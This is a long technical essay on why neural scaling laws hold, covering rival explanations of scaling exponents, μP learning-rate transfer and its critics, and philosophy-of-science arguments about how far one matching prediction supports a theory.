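The only measurement of the text that the theory requires is a check that next-token probabilities are peaked enough, and Liu and colleagues estimate that they are. They then evaluated Pythia, a family of public models with checkpoints saved throughout training, and found exponents close to 1/3 after subtracting a fitted constant for each model. OLMo, another public family, gave similar results. The random walks do not contradict the theory, because a walker with about 13 equally likely next steps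 does not have a peaked distribution.

The evidence for the proposed mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the exponent of 1/3. In the Pythia models, the scores at first grew roughly as t^(1/3), but later stopped growing while the loss continued to fall at the same rate. Liu and colleagues suppose that the pattern of the scores was still improving, but acknowledge that their solvable model cannot explain why this should also give an exponent of 1/3.

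*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) combines this result with two others into the hypothesis that loss falls as t^(−1/3) with training time t, as 1/width and as 1/depth, and that different texts or architectures change only the coefficients. For networks with the best ratio of width to depth, this gives an exponent of 1/3 for model size as well. When the exponent was fitted freely, four Pythia models gave values between 0.31 and 0.37. The Chinchilla values of 0.28 and 0.37 lie on either side of 1/3.

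Liu and Gore respond to the results of Cagnetta and colleagues. They accept that exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 describe early training, when the predicted probabilities are still fairly flat and the statistics of the data matter. They argue that the probabilities later become peaked and the exponent rises to about 1/3. This may be right, but "early training" is an odd description of the TinyStories and WikiText experiments, because each point on those curves is a run that made many passes over a small dataset.

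Part of the disagreement might come from how the irreducible loss is handled. Liu and Gore subtract a fitted constant for it before they measure a slope, and Cagnetta and colleagues apparently do not. As with the invented curve, that difference alone can make an exponent of 1/3 look like 0.19 or less. So we cannot use the published exponents to choose between the two theories until somebody analyses the same runs in the same way.

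### Where the predictions differ

| Explanation | Exponent for data | Effect of a different text |
|---|---|---|
| Usable context | γ/(2β), or 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.141 for WikiText | Changes with γ and β |
| Data dimension | Inversely proportional to d | Changes with d |
| Discrete skills | 1 − 1/z | Changes with the frequencies of skills |
| Softmax | 1/3 | None, as long as next tokens are fairly predictable |
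| Superposition | No prediction; loss falls as 1/width | Mostly changes the coefficient |

The most direct test would use artificial languages in which the experimenter can set γ and β separately. Cagnetta and colleagues cite earlier work with such data. Take two languages with γ = 0.3, one with β = 0.6 and one with β = 1.2. The usable-context theory predicts exponents of 0.25 and 0.125, so ten times more data should leave 56 per cent of the excess loss in the first language and 75 per cent in the second. If next tokens are predictable enough in both, the softmax theory predicts 46 per cent for each. Ideally, the experimenter would also calculate the irreducible loss from the language's rules instead of fitting it.

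Natural text may not vary enough for this. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) measured how quickly the influence of earlier text fades in ten collections. The exponents averaged 1.04, with a standard deviation of only 0.15. This exponent is a different quantity from β, but if β varies as little, the predicted differences between collections will mostly depend on γ.

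Another experiment would separate the amount of text from the amount of training by keeping the text fixed and training for longer, with enough regularisation to prevent overfitting. The two amounts grow together when a model sees each token once, which is why both theories can fit the same curves. According to the usable-context theory, the loss should stop falling near H_n*, because more passes over the same text do not reduce the sampling noise. Liu and Gore expect extra steps to lower the loss further, provided the dataset is already large and varied enough.

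WikiText allows a test without an artificial language. Its correlations decay at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so the learning curve should bend once there is enough text for the model to use context beyond that distance. If γ stays the same, the new value of β would predict the slope after the bend. The softmax theory gives no reason to expect a bend there.

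## Evidence from large-scale practice and the dispute over the state of theory

Scaling laws help developers plan large language models, but they hold only for well-tuned training runs. A company can rarely afford to train its largest model more than once, so it has to choose the learning rate from much smaller runs. The best-known theoretical tool for this is maximal update parameterisation, or μP, a set of rules for adjusting learning rates and starting weights as a network gets wider. Yang and Hu derived it in 2021 to study feature learning in infinitely wide networks.

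### How learning rates must change with width

*Tensor Programs V* (2022), which turned these rules into a tuning method, explains the problem with a linear network that has one input and n hidden units. If the input is 1, then

output = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ.

Under the usual settings, each u starts at about 1 and each v at about 1/√n, all with random signs. The products largely cancel, so the output also starts at about 1. A gradient step with a learning rate of 1 adds θuᵢ to each vᵢ and θvᵢ to each uᵢ, where θ depends on the error. The new output then contains two new sums:

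- θ(u₁² + … + uₙ²), from the change in the v's, which is about θn because squares cannot cancel;
- θ(v₁² + … + vₙ²), from the change in the u's, which is only about θ.

With 4,096 units, the first sum is about 4,096θ and the output explodes. Dividing the learning rate by n prevents this, but it also shrinks the second sum to θ/n, so the first layer hardly learns and training is lazy.

μP gives each layer its own learning rate. In this network, the v's start at about 1/n and have a learning rate of 1/n, while the u's have a learning rate of n. Both sums are then about θ at any width.

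The rules are different for Adam, because Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η, however large the gradient is. A hidden unit that adds up n inputs can therefore shift by about nη in one step, so η has to shrink as 1/n. A token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it at the input, is looked up directly without summing over n terms, so its learning rate can stay the same. The table shows what μP prescribes when a transformer becomes 16 times wider.

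| Part of the transformer | Learning rate with Adam | Typical starting weight |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Hidden layers | Divided by 16 | Divided by 4 |
| Output layer | Divided by 16 | Divided by 16 |

μP also divides attention scores by d, the length of the vectors being compared, instead of the usual √d, because training makes these vectors line up. Once the rules account for width, only a base learning rate remains to be tuned. If its best value is about the same at every width, one can find it on a small network and copy it to a large one.

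### Transfer experiments

*Tensor Programs V* first tested this on fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10. The best learning rate changed about tenfold between widths of 256 and 8,192 under the usual settings, but stayed nearly constant under μP. Larger tests used transformers.

| Large model | Size of the tuned model | With transferred settings | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model, 40 million weights | 4 million | Median translation score 35.33 | 35.00 when tuned directly with the same computation |
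| BERT-large, 350 million weights | 13 million | Test loss 1.683 | 1.731 with an established set of settings |
| GPT-3 model, 6.7 billion weights | 40 million | Validation loss 1.98 | 2.03 with the original settings |

In the translation and BERT experiments, training diverged when the researchers copied settings without μP. Tuning for the GPT-3 model took only 7 per cent as much computation as training it. The GPT-3 comparison is less well controlled than the others. The model with the original settings used a different form of attention by mistake, and it used 16-bit arithmetic, while the model with transferred settings needed 32-bit arithmetic to avoid numerical problems.

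The method does not cover regularisation settings such as dropout, because the right amount depends on the data as well as the network. *Tensor Programs V* deals mainly with training loss and says test loss should follow only where overfitting is not the main problem, so it may not follow when a model is fine-tuned on a small dataset. μP therefore helps training reach a low loss but does not explain why the generalisation gap is small.

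Several developers have adopted μP. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists open language models that used versions of it, including models from the Falcon team and Cohere. The evidence for commercial models is more indirect. Llama 4 used an internal technique called MetaP, and configuration files for Grok-2 suggest that it used μP. The GPT-4 report cites the transfer paper, which had co-authors at OpenAI, but the citation does not show that OpenAI used the method for GPT-4. Imbue, a company that supports the work of Simon and colleagues, says that μP is used in production-scale training but does not say by whom.

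### The gap between the theory and finite networks

The infinite-width argument shows that the best base learning rate should eventually settle as networks get wider, but not that it settles early enough to be useful. Nobody would need a large network if a small one already computed the same function, so the best learning rate has to settle while the function is still improving with width. *Tensor Programs V* calls it a theoretical puzzle that this happens.

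Theorists have made some progress in explaining why learning rates transfer across network widths. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), Hayou gave the first formal proof of this transfer, but only for linear networks. Noci and colleagues found that sharpness behaves almost identically across widths under μP. This would help explain the transfer, since sharpness limits the learning rates at which training is stable.

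In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) point out three assumptions in the derivation that do not hold in practice. The first is that width goes to infinity while the number of training steps stays finite, but real runs have many more steps than units per layer. The second is that the dataset stays fixed, but developers usually add data as models grow. The third is that each weight update lines up fully with the layer's inputs, which measurements contradict.

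Kosson and colleagues examined this last assumption in LLaMA-style networks. How much an update changes a layer's output depends on the update's size relative to the weights, and on how much better it lines up with the inputs than the weights do. At the start of training, the weights are random and do not line up with the inputs. In a layer 16 times wider, an update of the same relative size then changes the output four times as much, and μP compensates by making relative updates four times smaller. But in the experiments, the updates soon stopped lining up with the inputs better than the weights did, and from then on μP's updates were too small in the wide networks.

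Weight decay corrected the error. Once the shrinking from weight decay balances the growth from updates, the relative size of an Adam update is proportional to √(ηλ), where λ is the strength of the decay. If μP divides η by 16 and λ stays the same, relative updates become four times smaller. If λ is also multiplied by 16, they are the same size at both widths. Learning rates transferred well only when λ was increased in this way, which cancels μP's rule for most of training. Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP mainly works as a warm-up, keeping early steps small in wide networks. A stronger ordinary warm-up gave most of the same benefit.

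Kalra and Barkeshli investigated a different cause. Their standard version of a transformer already divides all learning rates by the width. μP differs from it in four ways, and they tested all 16 combinations. Keeping the embedding learning rate constant as width grows was enough to make the standard version transfer about as well as μP. Reversing that change in μP made training unstable again. The two explanations are compatible, because every version used the weight decay adjustment that Kosson and colleagues found necessary.

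They also measure how costly a slightly wrong learning rate becomes as networks grow. Suppose the achievable improvement in loss shrinks with width n as n^(−α), the shift in the best learning rate (on a logarithmic scale) shrinks as n^(−β), and the curvature of the loss around the best learning rate changes as n^γ. The exponent

κ = α − 2β + γ

then shows whether errors in the transferred rate matter less with width (κ below 0) or more (κ above 0). For μP they measured −2.64 in one set of experiments. With a fixed number of training tokens per weight, adding weight decay made the loss easier to predict but made transfer less robust.

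Results on larger models conflict. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, compared transfer with a formula fitted to smaller runs, in which the best learning rate is proportional to

(number of weights)^(−0.22) × (number of tokens)^(−0.35).

Under the fitted formula, doubling the model's size lowers the learning rate by about 14 per cent, and doubling the data lowers it by about 22 per cent. The formula was tested against an extended version of μP on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. The models had 4 and 12 billion weights and were trained on 500 billion tokens. The formula led to clearly better scores on two collections of exam-style questions.

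Zhou and colleagues also gained nothing from tuning embeddings or other parts separately. This may be because the fitted formula lowers the learning rate more slowly with width than Kalra and Barkeshli's standard version did. By contrast, *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) tuned separate settings for 13 kinds of component in a model with 50 million weights, and found that copying these settings to larger language models sped up training. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, cites extensive experiments by Lingle which confirmed that the transfer method works but showed that it is sensitive to details of the architecture.

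### Forecasting a large model's loss

OpenAI made the best-known forecast of this kind for GPT-4. It fitted

L(C) = aC^b + c

to smaller models trained with the same methods, where C is the amount of computation and c the irreducible loss. None of these models used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the large run began, without using any results from it, and the final loss on the company's own code matched closely.

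How impressive this is depends on how much the loss could have varied. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published exponents and finds that nearly all are about 0.05 for computation when the irreducible loss is left out. With that exponent, 10,000 times more computation lowers the loss by only 37 per cent. With an exponent of 0.06, the loss would fall by 42 per cent, so the forecast would be 9 per cent lower. An error of that size would be large in practice. The GPT-3 model with transferred settings had a loss only 2.5 per cent below the retrained baseline's, yet it performed about as well as the original GPT-3 model twice its size.

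The GPT-4 forecast confirms an empirical law over a very long range, but it does not test any theory of where the law comes from, because a, b and c were all free parameters.

Fitted laws can also fail beyond their range. Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), noticed that two of their laws, one predicting loss from computation and the other from the amount of data, contradict each other at large scale. Their recommended models used so little additional data that the first law would eventually predict a lower loss than the second allows. The scale at which this happens depends strongly on the exact exponents. They also recommended increasing model size as the 0.73 power of computation, so a model trained with ten times the computation would be 5.4 times as large. Hoffmann and colleagues later recommended roughly the square root, or 3.2 times, with the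 rest of the added computation used to train on more data.

Particular abilities are harder to forecast than average loss. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that a model's loss predicts its performance on other tasks, but that on some tasks performance starts to improve only when the loss falls below a threshold. Suppose four small models all have losses above the threshold for a multiple-choice test with four options. They will all score about 25 per cent, so their scores show no trend to extrapolate, even if the next model's loss is perfectly predictable.

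A lower loss does not guarantee improvement on every test either. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, the GPT-3 model with transferred settings scored 73.5 per cent without examples, and the retrained baseline scored 70.8. When both models first saw several solved examples, the baseline did better, scoring 77.1 per cent to the other model's 74.7.

### The case for a learning mechanics

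Researchers can accept all these results and still disagree about the state of theory, because some want predictions from it and others want explanations, guarantees or practical help.

Simon and colleagues see a theory emerging that they call "learning mechanics", after branches of physics such as statistical mechanics. It would describe training through overall quantities such as loss and sharpness instead of individual weights. For this theory, they value accurate predictions for typical cases above rigorous bounds for the worst case. They compare the study of learning rates and similar settings to the use of the Reynolds number, with which engineers can predict whether water in a pipe will flow smoothly or turbulently without calculating the flow itself. μP likewise gives the change in learning rate without predicting the weights.

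Simon and colleagues also want the theory to follow from first principles, to be useful, and to have openly stated limits. μP meets these demands only in part. It makes a quantitative prediction that many experiments support, but experiments by Kosson and colleagues show that an important step in its derivation fails early in training. The GPT-4 forecast was accurate at a much larger scale, but it does not follow from first principles. Simon and colleagues regard calculating scaling exponents in advance as a decisive test for any theory of scaling laws, and acknowledge that no existing framework passes it reliably across realistic settings.

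Much of the programme also depends on the Discretization Hypothesis, the idea that real networks approximate infinitely large ones and that finite size saves computation but worsens performance. The hypothesis would be refuted if finite size had a general benefit that could not be obtained another way. *Tensor Programs V* provides some evidence for it. When GPT-3-style transformers with widths from 256 to 32,768 were trained under μP, wider networks did at least as well as narrower ones at almost every point in training. Under the usual settings, wider networks sometimes did worse, so the hypothesis can hold only if the settings scale correctly.

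### Is the theory useful, and is it about the right thing?

Critics judge the programme mainly by how useful it is. They argue that most of its results reproduce phenomena that experimenters had already found, and that engineers who train language models seldom need them. They accept μP as an exception, but point out that its rules can also be found by trial and error or with a toy model. They add that learning mechanics would not reveal which algorithm a particular network has learned, so it could not be used to audit that network.

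The calculation with u's and v's supports them on the toy model, and Zhou and colleagues' fitted formula shows that engineers can sometimes do better without μP. But the history of μP counts against them, because the tuning method came out of Yang and Hu's work to understand infinitely wide networks. Simon and colleagues themselves write that theory plays little role in everyday practice. They expect it to help with separate parts of training, such as learning rates and optimisers, long before it can explain a whole language model.

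Others think that theorists have been studying the wrong object. They argue that no method can generalise on arbitrary data, so the success of language models must reflect structure in text that nobody has yet described well. Sophisticated theories of training have explained little about the largest models, which these critics take as evidence that the missing part is a theory of data.

Some observations fit this view. Simon and colleagues cite experiments in which two kinds of image generator, one convolutional and one transformer-based, produced nearly identical images from the same random noise. If very different architectures learn almost the same thing, the data must determine much of what they learn. Simon and colleagues also caution that apparent similarities between networks' internal representations can depend heavily on how researchers measure them.

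But μP is evidence that a theory of training can succeed without a theory of data. Its rules for width use no property of the text or images. The rules do not give the base learning rate, which has to be measured, and *Tensor Programs V* warns that its best value may not carry over to different data. The no-free-lunch theorem does not show that data matters more than training, because a program that only stores sentences and looks them up would fail on new text, whatever structure the text had. Simon and colleagues therefore answer that both theories are necessary, and they list a theory of natural data among the field's open problems.

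### Wilson's case for existing theory

Wilson disagrees that the central facts about generalisation are still a mystery. In Wilson's view, a learner can avoid overfitting even with a very large set of possible functions, as long as it prefers simple functions among those that fit the data. Wilson calls this preference a soft inductive bias. The penalised polynomial of order 150 has such a bias. If the chosen function is simple and fits the data well, PAC-Bayes and compression bounds guarantee a low test loss. Wilson does treat some features of neural networks as more distinctive, including their ability to learn representations.

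The compression bounds for LLaMA2 support this position at a realistic scale, since they prove that models with up to 70 billion weights do better than guessing. They are less helpful for comparing models, since the bound is higher for the 70-billion-weight model than for the 7-billion-weight one. They are also available only after training, whereas OpenAI needed an estimate of the loss before the GPT-4 run. A fitted curve could provide that estimate, though without a guarantee.

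Simon and colleagues accept that a preference for simple functions is an important part of why neural networks generalise, but object that one still has to show how gradient descent, the architecture and the data produce that preference. This matters particularly for large language models, because most of their test loss is also training loss, which a compression bound takes as given. In *Tensor Programs V*, transformers of width 8,192 reached a lower training loss under μP than under the usual settings, even with the best learning rate for each. That difference cannot be predicted from theorems about simplicity without a theory of how training reaches its solution.

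## How far one matching quantity supports a theory

Simon and colleagues want theories of training to make numerical predictions that researchers can check with simple, repeatable measurements. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1840s about how much support a theory gains when such a prediction succeeds. That depends largely on how likely the same success would have been if the theory were wrong.

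### Bayes' rule

The odds on a theory are the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, a match between prediction and measurement changes them as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the match if the theory is right) / (chance of the match if it is wrong).

Suppose we gave the theory a 20 per cent chance of being right before the test, and that a match had a 90 per cent chance if the theory is right, with the other 10 per cent allowing for measurement error.

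| Chance of the match under rival explanations | Odds multiplied by | Probability of the theory afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 20% |
| 30% | 3 | 43% |
| 2% | 45 | 92% |

The calculated and measured numbers agree equally well in all three rows, so a plot of the agreement would not show which row applies. Raising the theory's own chance of a match from 90 to 100 per cent would increase the factor only from 45 to 50.

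The chance under rivals is an average over all the ways the theory could be wrong, weighted by how plausible they are. It includes explanations nobody has thought of, so it is usually a rough guess. Researchers often compare their theory with a single weak rival instead. Mayo (2025) discusses an example with swans in *Severe Testing*. One white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, so it favours the hypothesis that 90 per cent of swans are white over that one by an infinite factor. But it does almost nothing to show that the share is 90 per cent rather than 30.

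### What makes a match surprising

A precise prediction is less likely to match by luck. Cagnetta and colleagues' formula γ/(2β) gave a scaling exponent between about 0.16 and 0.21 for TinyStories, at 95 per cent confidence. If the rival theories make every exponent from 0 to 0.5 equally likely, they give a 10 per cent chance of a value in that range, so a match multiplies the odds in favour of the formula by 9.5. For WikiText the range was 0.09 to 0.19, twice as wide, so the factor is half as large. A rival that predicts nearly the same value can reduce the factor to about 1, as happened with low rank and small nuclear norm in the early matrix experiments.

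A theory with one free parameter can match one measured number whether it is right or wrong, so the match doesn't change the odds that the theory is right. A match can support the theory once other data have fixed the parameter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes John Worrall's example, the wave theory of light. The theory does not give the wavelength of sodium light, but one can calculate it from the fringes that the light makes behind two slits. Those fringes support the calculated wavelength only if there is other evidence that light is a wave. With the wavelength fixed, the theory predicts the pattern behind a single slit, and a match there supports the wave theory. OpenAI tested its forecast for GPT-4 similarly, by fitting the curve's three constants to small models and then checking the curve against the large one.

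The number of quantities the researchers tried also matters. Suppose they compare 40 quantities with test loss, about as many as Jiang and colleagues did, and each has a 2 per cent chance of matching by luck. If the 40 are independent, the chance that at least one matches is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or 55 per cent. Learning only that at least one matched then raises the odds that any of the 40 theories is right by a factor of at most 1.8, not 45.

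Finally, the measurement must be independent of the calculation. The central flow assumes that sharpness stays at 2/η once it reaches that value, so observing this doesn't further support the theory. The same objection partly applies to the formula γ/(2β), because γ comes from models on the learning curve that the formula is meant to explain.

### Does it matter which came first?

Philosophers say that a theory accommodates a result if somebody designed the theory to fit it, and predicts the result if the theory fits without having been designed to. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, explain why prediction often seems more impressive. In their example, Penny sees part of the data, proposes a theory and accurately predicts the rest. Annie sees all the data before building a theory that fits them, so her theory may also fit the noise.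 In machine-learning terms, we know the test loss of Penny's theory but only the training loss of Annie's.

If we can inspect both theories, however, we can check for overfitting directly. Hitchcock and Sober use Akaike's information criterion, which scores a model by

ln(probability of the data under its best-fitting version) − number of adjustable parameters.

An additional parameter therefore improves the score only if it makes the data more than e ≈ 2.7 times as probable. Once we know the two scores, knowing that Penny predicted and Annie accommodated adds nothing. It helps only when we do not know the theories or how their authors arrived at them.

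In Patrick Maher's coin example, one person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another predicts all 100 results before the first toss, gets the first 99 right, and has also predicted heads for the last one. We would trust only the second forecaster, who almost certainly has a reliable method, because the chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹. Marc Lange replied with a variant in which the tosses alternate between heads and tails. Both forecasters then seem about equally credible, since anyone can see the pattern.

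Others have denied that timing matters in itself. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1843 that successful predictions impress "the ignorant vulgar" and should not impress scientists. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, and that this reason makes the hypothesis more credible, so a lucky guess gains nothing from coming before the data. Colin Howson gave a counterexample to the idea that data used to build a hypothesis can never support it. If we draw many tickets from an urn, with replacement, and 30 per cent are black, the draws strongly support the hypothesis that about 30 per cent of the tickets in the urn are black, even though we built the hypothesis from those draws.

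The date of a measurement alone does seem irrelevant. Astronomers had measured the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it, but he apparently did not use it to construct general relativity, so it still counts as a prediction in the sense used here. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, finds an advantage in having the data before the hypothesis, because nobody can have manipulated data to fit a hypothesis that did not yet exist. Even an honest researcher who already knows the predicted exponent may settle, without noticing, on the range of training runs that gives it.

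Even so, most people would object to a scientist who pretended to have predicted a result. *State of the field* quotes Gardner's comparison of this lie with fabricating data. The lie matters because readers use whether the theory came before the result to judge what they cannot see, such as how many versions of the theory the author tried. Readers learn little from the order when a derivation is public and has no adjustable constants, as with the stability limit of 2/η. They learn more from it when judging a measure like Rényi sharpness, which has a constant tuned to the networks it was tested on. Predicting ungrokking helped Varma and colleagues' account of grokking in a different way, because they had no reports of ungrokking to design the account around.

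### Severe tests

In Mayo's account, data support a hypothesis only if they agree with it and the test would, with high probability, have produced worse agreement if the hypothesis were false. She calls such a test severe. The probability describes the whole testing procedure, including how the researchers chose the hypothesis and which results they would have reported, and she does not assign probabilities to theories themselves.

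The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea of a severe test with a study of child-rearing that compared many early experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. The study found several high correlations, but with so many comparisons, some would probably have appeared even if none of the experiences had any effect, so it did not test any of the correlations severely. By contrast, suppose a teacher averages a class's exam scores and concludes that the average is 520. This claim comes entirely from the data, but it could hardly have fitted them if it were false, so it passes a severe test.

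Mayo objects to comparing theories by the ratio in Bayes' rule alone, because the ratio for two given hypotheses is the same whether someone chose them before or after seeing the data. The statistician Barnard pointed out that there is always a rival hypothesis on which things had to turn out as they did, which gives the data a probability of 1. A Bayesian can reply that such a hypothesis deserves a tiny probability to begin with, or can count the search as part of the evidence, as in the calculation with 40 quantities. Both replies work only if readers know about the search, and they won't learn about it from a paper that reports only the successful quantity.

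Severity has its own problem with large theories. For more than two centuries, Newton's theory of gravity passed tests that general relativity would also have passed, within the precision of the instruments. By Mayo's definition, none of them severely tested Newton's theory as a whole. She proposes testing smaller claims separately, for instance that a particular force falls with the square of the distance over a certain range, and building up to larger theories from those.

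### Auxiliary assumptions

The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued that experiments test hypotheses only in groups, as *The Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains. For example, using the kernel formula to predict a network's test loss means assuming that the features stay fixed, that Gaussian variables can replace the eigenfunctions, and that the eigenvalues are estimated well. Testing the prediction also requires that the code measuring the loss works.

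Bayes' rule shows how an uncertain auxiliary assumption weakens a test. In the earlier example, a match had a 90 per cent chance under the theory and a 2 per cent chance under its rivals. If the prediction also depends on an assumption that has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and a match under the theory has only a 2 per cent chance when the assumption is false, then the overall chance of a match under the theory is the average of 90 and 2, or 46 per cent.

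| | Odds after a match | Odds after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary assumption certain | Multiplied by 45 | Divided by 9.8 |
| Auxiliary assumption 50% likely | Multiplied by 23 | Divided by 1.8 |

The doubtful assumption halves the support that a success gives the theory, and it makes a failure almost no evidence against the theory, since one can blame the assumption instead. Blaming the assumption is sometimes correct. In the 1840s Uranus did not follow the orbit astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. Adams and Le Verrier kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were no further planets, and in 1846 observers found Neptune less than a degree from where Le Verrier had predicted. Le Verrier later tried to explain Mercury's orbit with another planet, but no such planet exists, and the error was in Newton's theory.

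The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed that scientists may change an auxiliary assumption to save a theory, provided the change leads to new predictions that they can test. Buchholz and Raidl (2022) apply this rule to machine learning in *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks*. The Neptune hypothesis met the condition because anyone with a good telescope could look for the planet. The rule does not settle which assumption is at fault, but it makes a failed prediction harder to excuse. A theorist who blames the failure on the network's finite width should calculate how the error shrinks with width, then train wider networks.

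### Five claims that one match may seem to support

Suppose a theorist solves a simplified network, calculates that some quantity should be 0.30, and measures 0.30 in a real network that generalises well. Someone might take this result as support for any of five claims, which need different evidence:

1. *The calculation is right.* A proof would establish this, and simulations of the simplified network can stand in for missing steps. A match in a real network is weaker evidence, because errors can cancel out.
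2. *The simplified model describes this regime.* The theorist should measure the assumptions directly, for instance how far the features move, and compare several quantities over a range of widths, learning rates and dataset sizes. It helps if the model also predicts where agreement should end.
3. *The proposed mechanism operates.* Different mechanisms can produce the same number. In the Pythia language models, the exponent stayed near 1/3 even after the scores had stopped growing in the way the softmax theory describes. The theorist has to measure the intermediate steps and check that the number changes when an experiment blocks one of them.
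4. *The mechanism causes good generalisation.* This requires changing the mechanism while keeping the data, the training loss and other plausible causes the same, and finding that the test loss changes. The mechanism should also behave differently, or have a different effect, when the labels are random.
5. *The result extends to other networks.* The theorist has to predict values for architectures, datasets and sizes that played no part in developing the theory, and state where the predictions should fail.

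*When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026), a theoretical paper on networks with coarsely rounded weights, grades its evidence in a similar way. It draws theorem-level conclusions only from analytic formulas and verified examples. An exhaustive check supports conclusions only about the finite case it covers, and a controlled simulation isolates one predicted mechanism. Studies of pretrained models can show whether that mechanism is present in them. The paper never treats training's failure to find a solution as proof that none exists.

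When a theory combines separate claims, a match that supports one can look like evidence for the others. Suppose a theory consists of a statement A about where sharpness settles and a statement B that low sharpness causes low test loss. If A and B are independent and each has a 50 per cent probability, the whole theory starts at 25 per cent. A measurement that multiplies the odds on A by 45 raises A to 98 per cent and the whole theory to 49 per cent. The theory's probability has nearly doubled, yet B is still at 50 per cent. Lange, borrowing a term from Nelson Goodman, calls such a theory an arbitrary conjunction, because evidence for one part does not support the other. To avoid mistaking evidence for A as evidence for B, the theorist has to derive both from a common source or test B separately.

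Uncertainty also compounds across the five claims. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all five are true is only about 33 per cent.

### Perrin and Avogadro's number

The classic case of a number that persuaded scientists is Avogadro's number, N, the number of molecules in two grams of hydrogen. At the start of the twentieth century, some physicists and chemists still doubted that molecules were real. The French physicist Jean Perrin studied microscopic grains suspended in liquid. If molecules constantly knock against the grains, the grains should thin out with height, as air does in the atmosphere. Counting them at two heights gives

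N = RT·ln(n₁/n₂) / (wh),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of grains at the lower and upper height, h is the distance between the two, w is the weight of a grain less its buoyancy, T is the temperature and R is the gas constant. Suppose w is 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ newtons and the number of grains halves every 0.03 millimetres at 20 °C. Then N is about 7 × 10²³.

Einstein's theory of Brownian motion gave two more ways to determine N, from how far the grains drift in a given time and from how much they rotate. According to the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* for Perrin, the three methods gave 6.82, 6.88 and 6.5 × 10²³. Other methods did not involve grains under a microscope. The Collected Papers of Albert Einstein report that Einstein obtained 6.56 × 10²³ from the viscosity of solutions, close to the values from the kinetic theory of gases and from Planck's formula for heat radiation. Einstein also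 showed that the blue of the sky depends on density fluctuations caused by molecules, which provides another method. *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science* recounts that Perrin eventually described thirteen ways to determine N.

The first determination supports very little on its own, because N is a free parameter and some value will fit, as with the fringes behind the two slits. The other twelve test the theory. If each multiplied the theory's odds by only 3, together they would multiply them by 3¹², or about 530,000. Without molecules, there would be no obvious reason for the colour of the sky and the viscosity of a sugar solution to give the same number.

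This multiplication is valid only if the routes do not share an error. If a mistake about the size of the grains produced one agreement, it could also produce the next, which would then add no support. Perrin's three values all depend on the size of the grains, and all are between 8 and 14 per cent above the modern one, 6.02 × 10²³. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than their agreement with a value based on light. Perrin also checked his auxiliary assumptions. When critics doubted that Stokes's formula for the drag on a sphere held for such small particles, he tested it on the grains.

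Perrin concluded that the existence of molecules had "a probability bordering on certainty" (quoted in Chemistry World's *Questioning the purpose of science*). Van Fraassen (2008) disputes this reading in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, arguing that the usual story distorts both the work and its significance. In his view, Perrin showed how to connect the theory's quantities to measurements that agree, which is an achievement whether or not one believes in unobservable things. Others hold that the agreement supports the existence and number of discrete particles, but not everything else that atomic theories of the time assumed about them.

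That middle position also suits neural networks, where theorists rarely have more than one or two ways to estimate a quantity. The TinyStories experiments show how useful a second way can be. The β measured from the text agreed with the value implied by most models' use of longer contexts. It disagreed for the LLaMA-style model, although that model's overall learning curve still fitted the theory. For the learning coefficient λ, one could compare the sampling estimate with how fast test loss falls and with how coarsely one can round the weights. Agreement among the three would be stronger evidence than greater precision in any one of them.

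### Proposals for stricter tests

In 2019, Forde and Paganini, in *The Scientific Method in the Science of Machine Learning*, complained that papers in the field hardly ever state a hypothesis before the experiment or test it statistically. They accept "explorimentation", or trying things to see what happens, as a way to find hypotheses but not as a test of them. They recommend a method from particle physics, which in its simplest form describes a network's performance as

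baseline + μ × expected improvement.

If μ is 1, the proposed change works as predicted, and if it is 0, the change does nothing. The dataset, optimiser, starting weights and other settings also affect performance, so researchers should measure their effects in separate runs and include them as uncertainties. Suppose a new type of unit is predicted to raise accuracy by 1 point, but ordinary changes in the other settings move accuracy by 2 points either way. A gain of 1 point is then compatible with both values of μ. Forde and Paganini think it plausible that a significant share of claimed records have this problem.

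They also support registered reports, in which reviewers accept a study based on its question and methods, before anyone knows the result. Of 127 such reports in biomedicine and psychology, 61 per cent published negative results. But *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI publication venues do not require preregistration, the public recording of hypotheses and plans before an experiment. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, asks developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion, and gives full credit only if they also disclose whether they registered this in advance.

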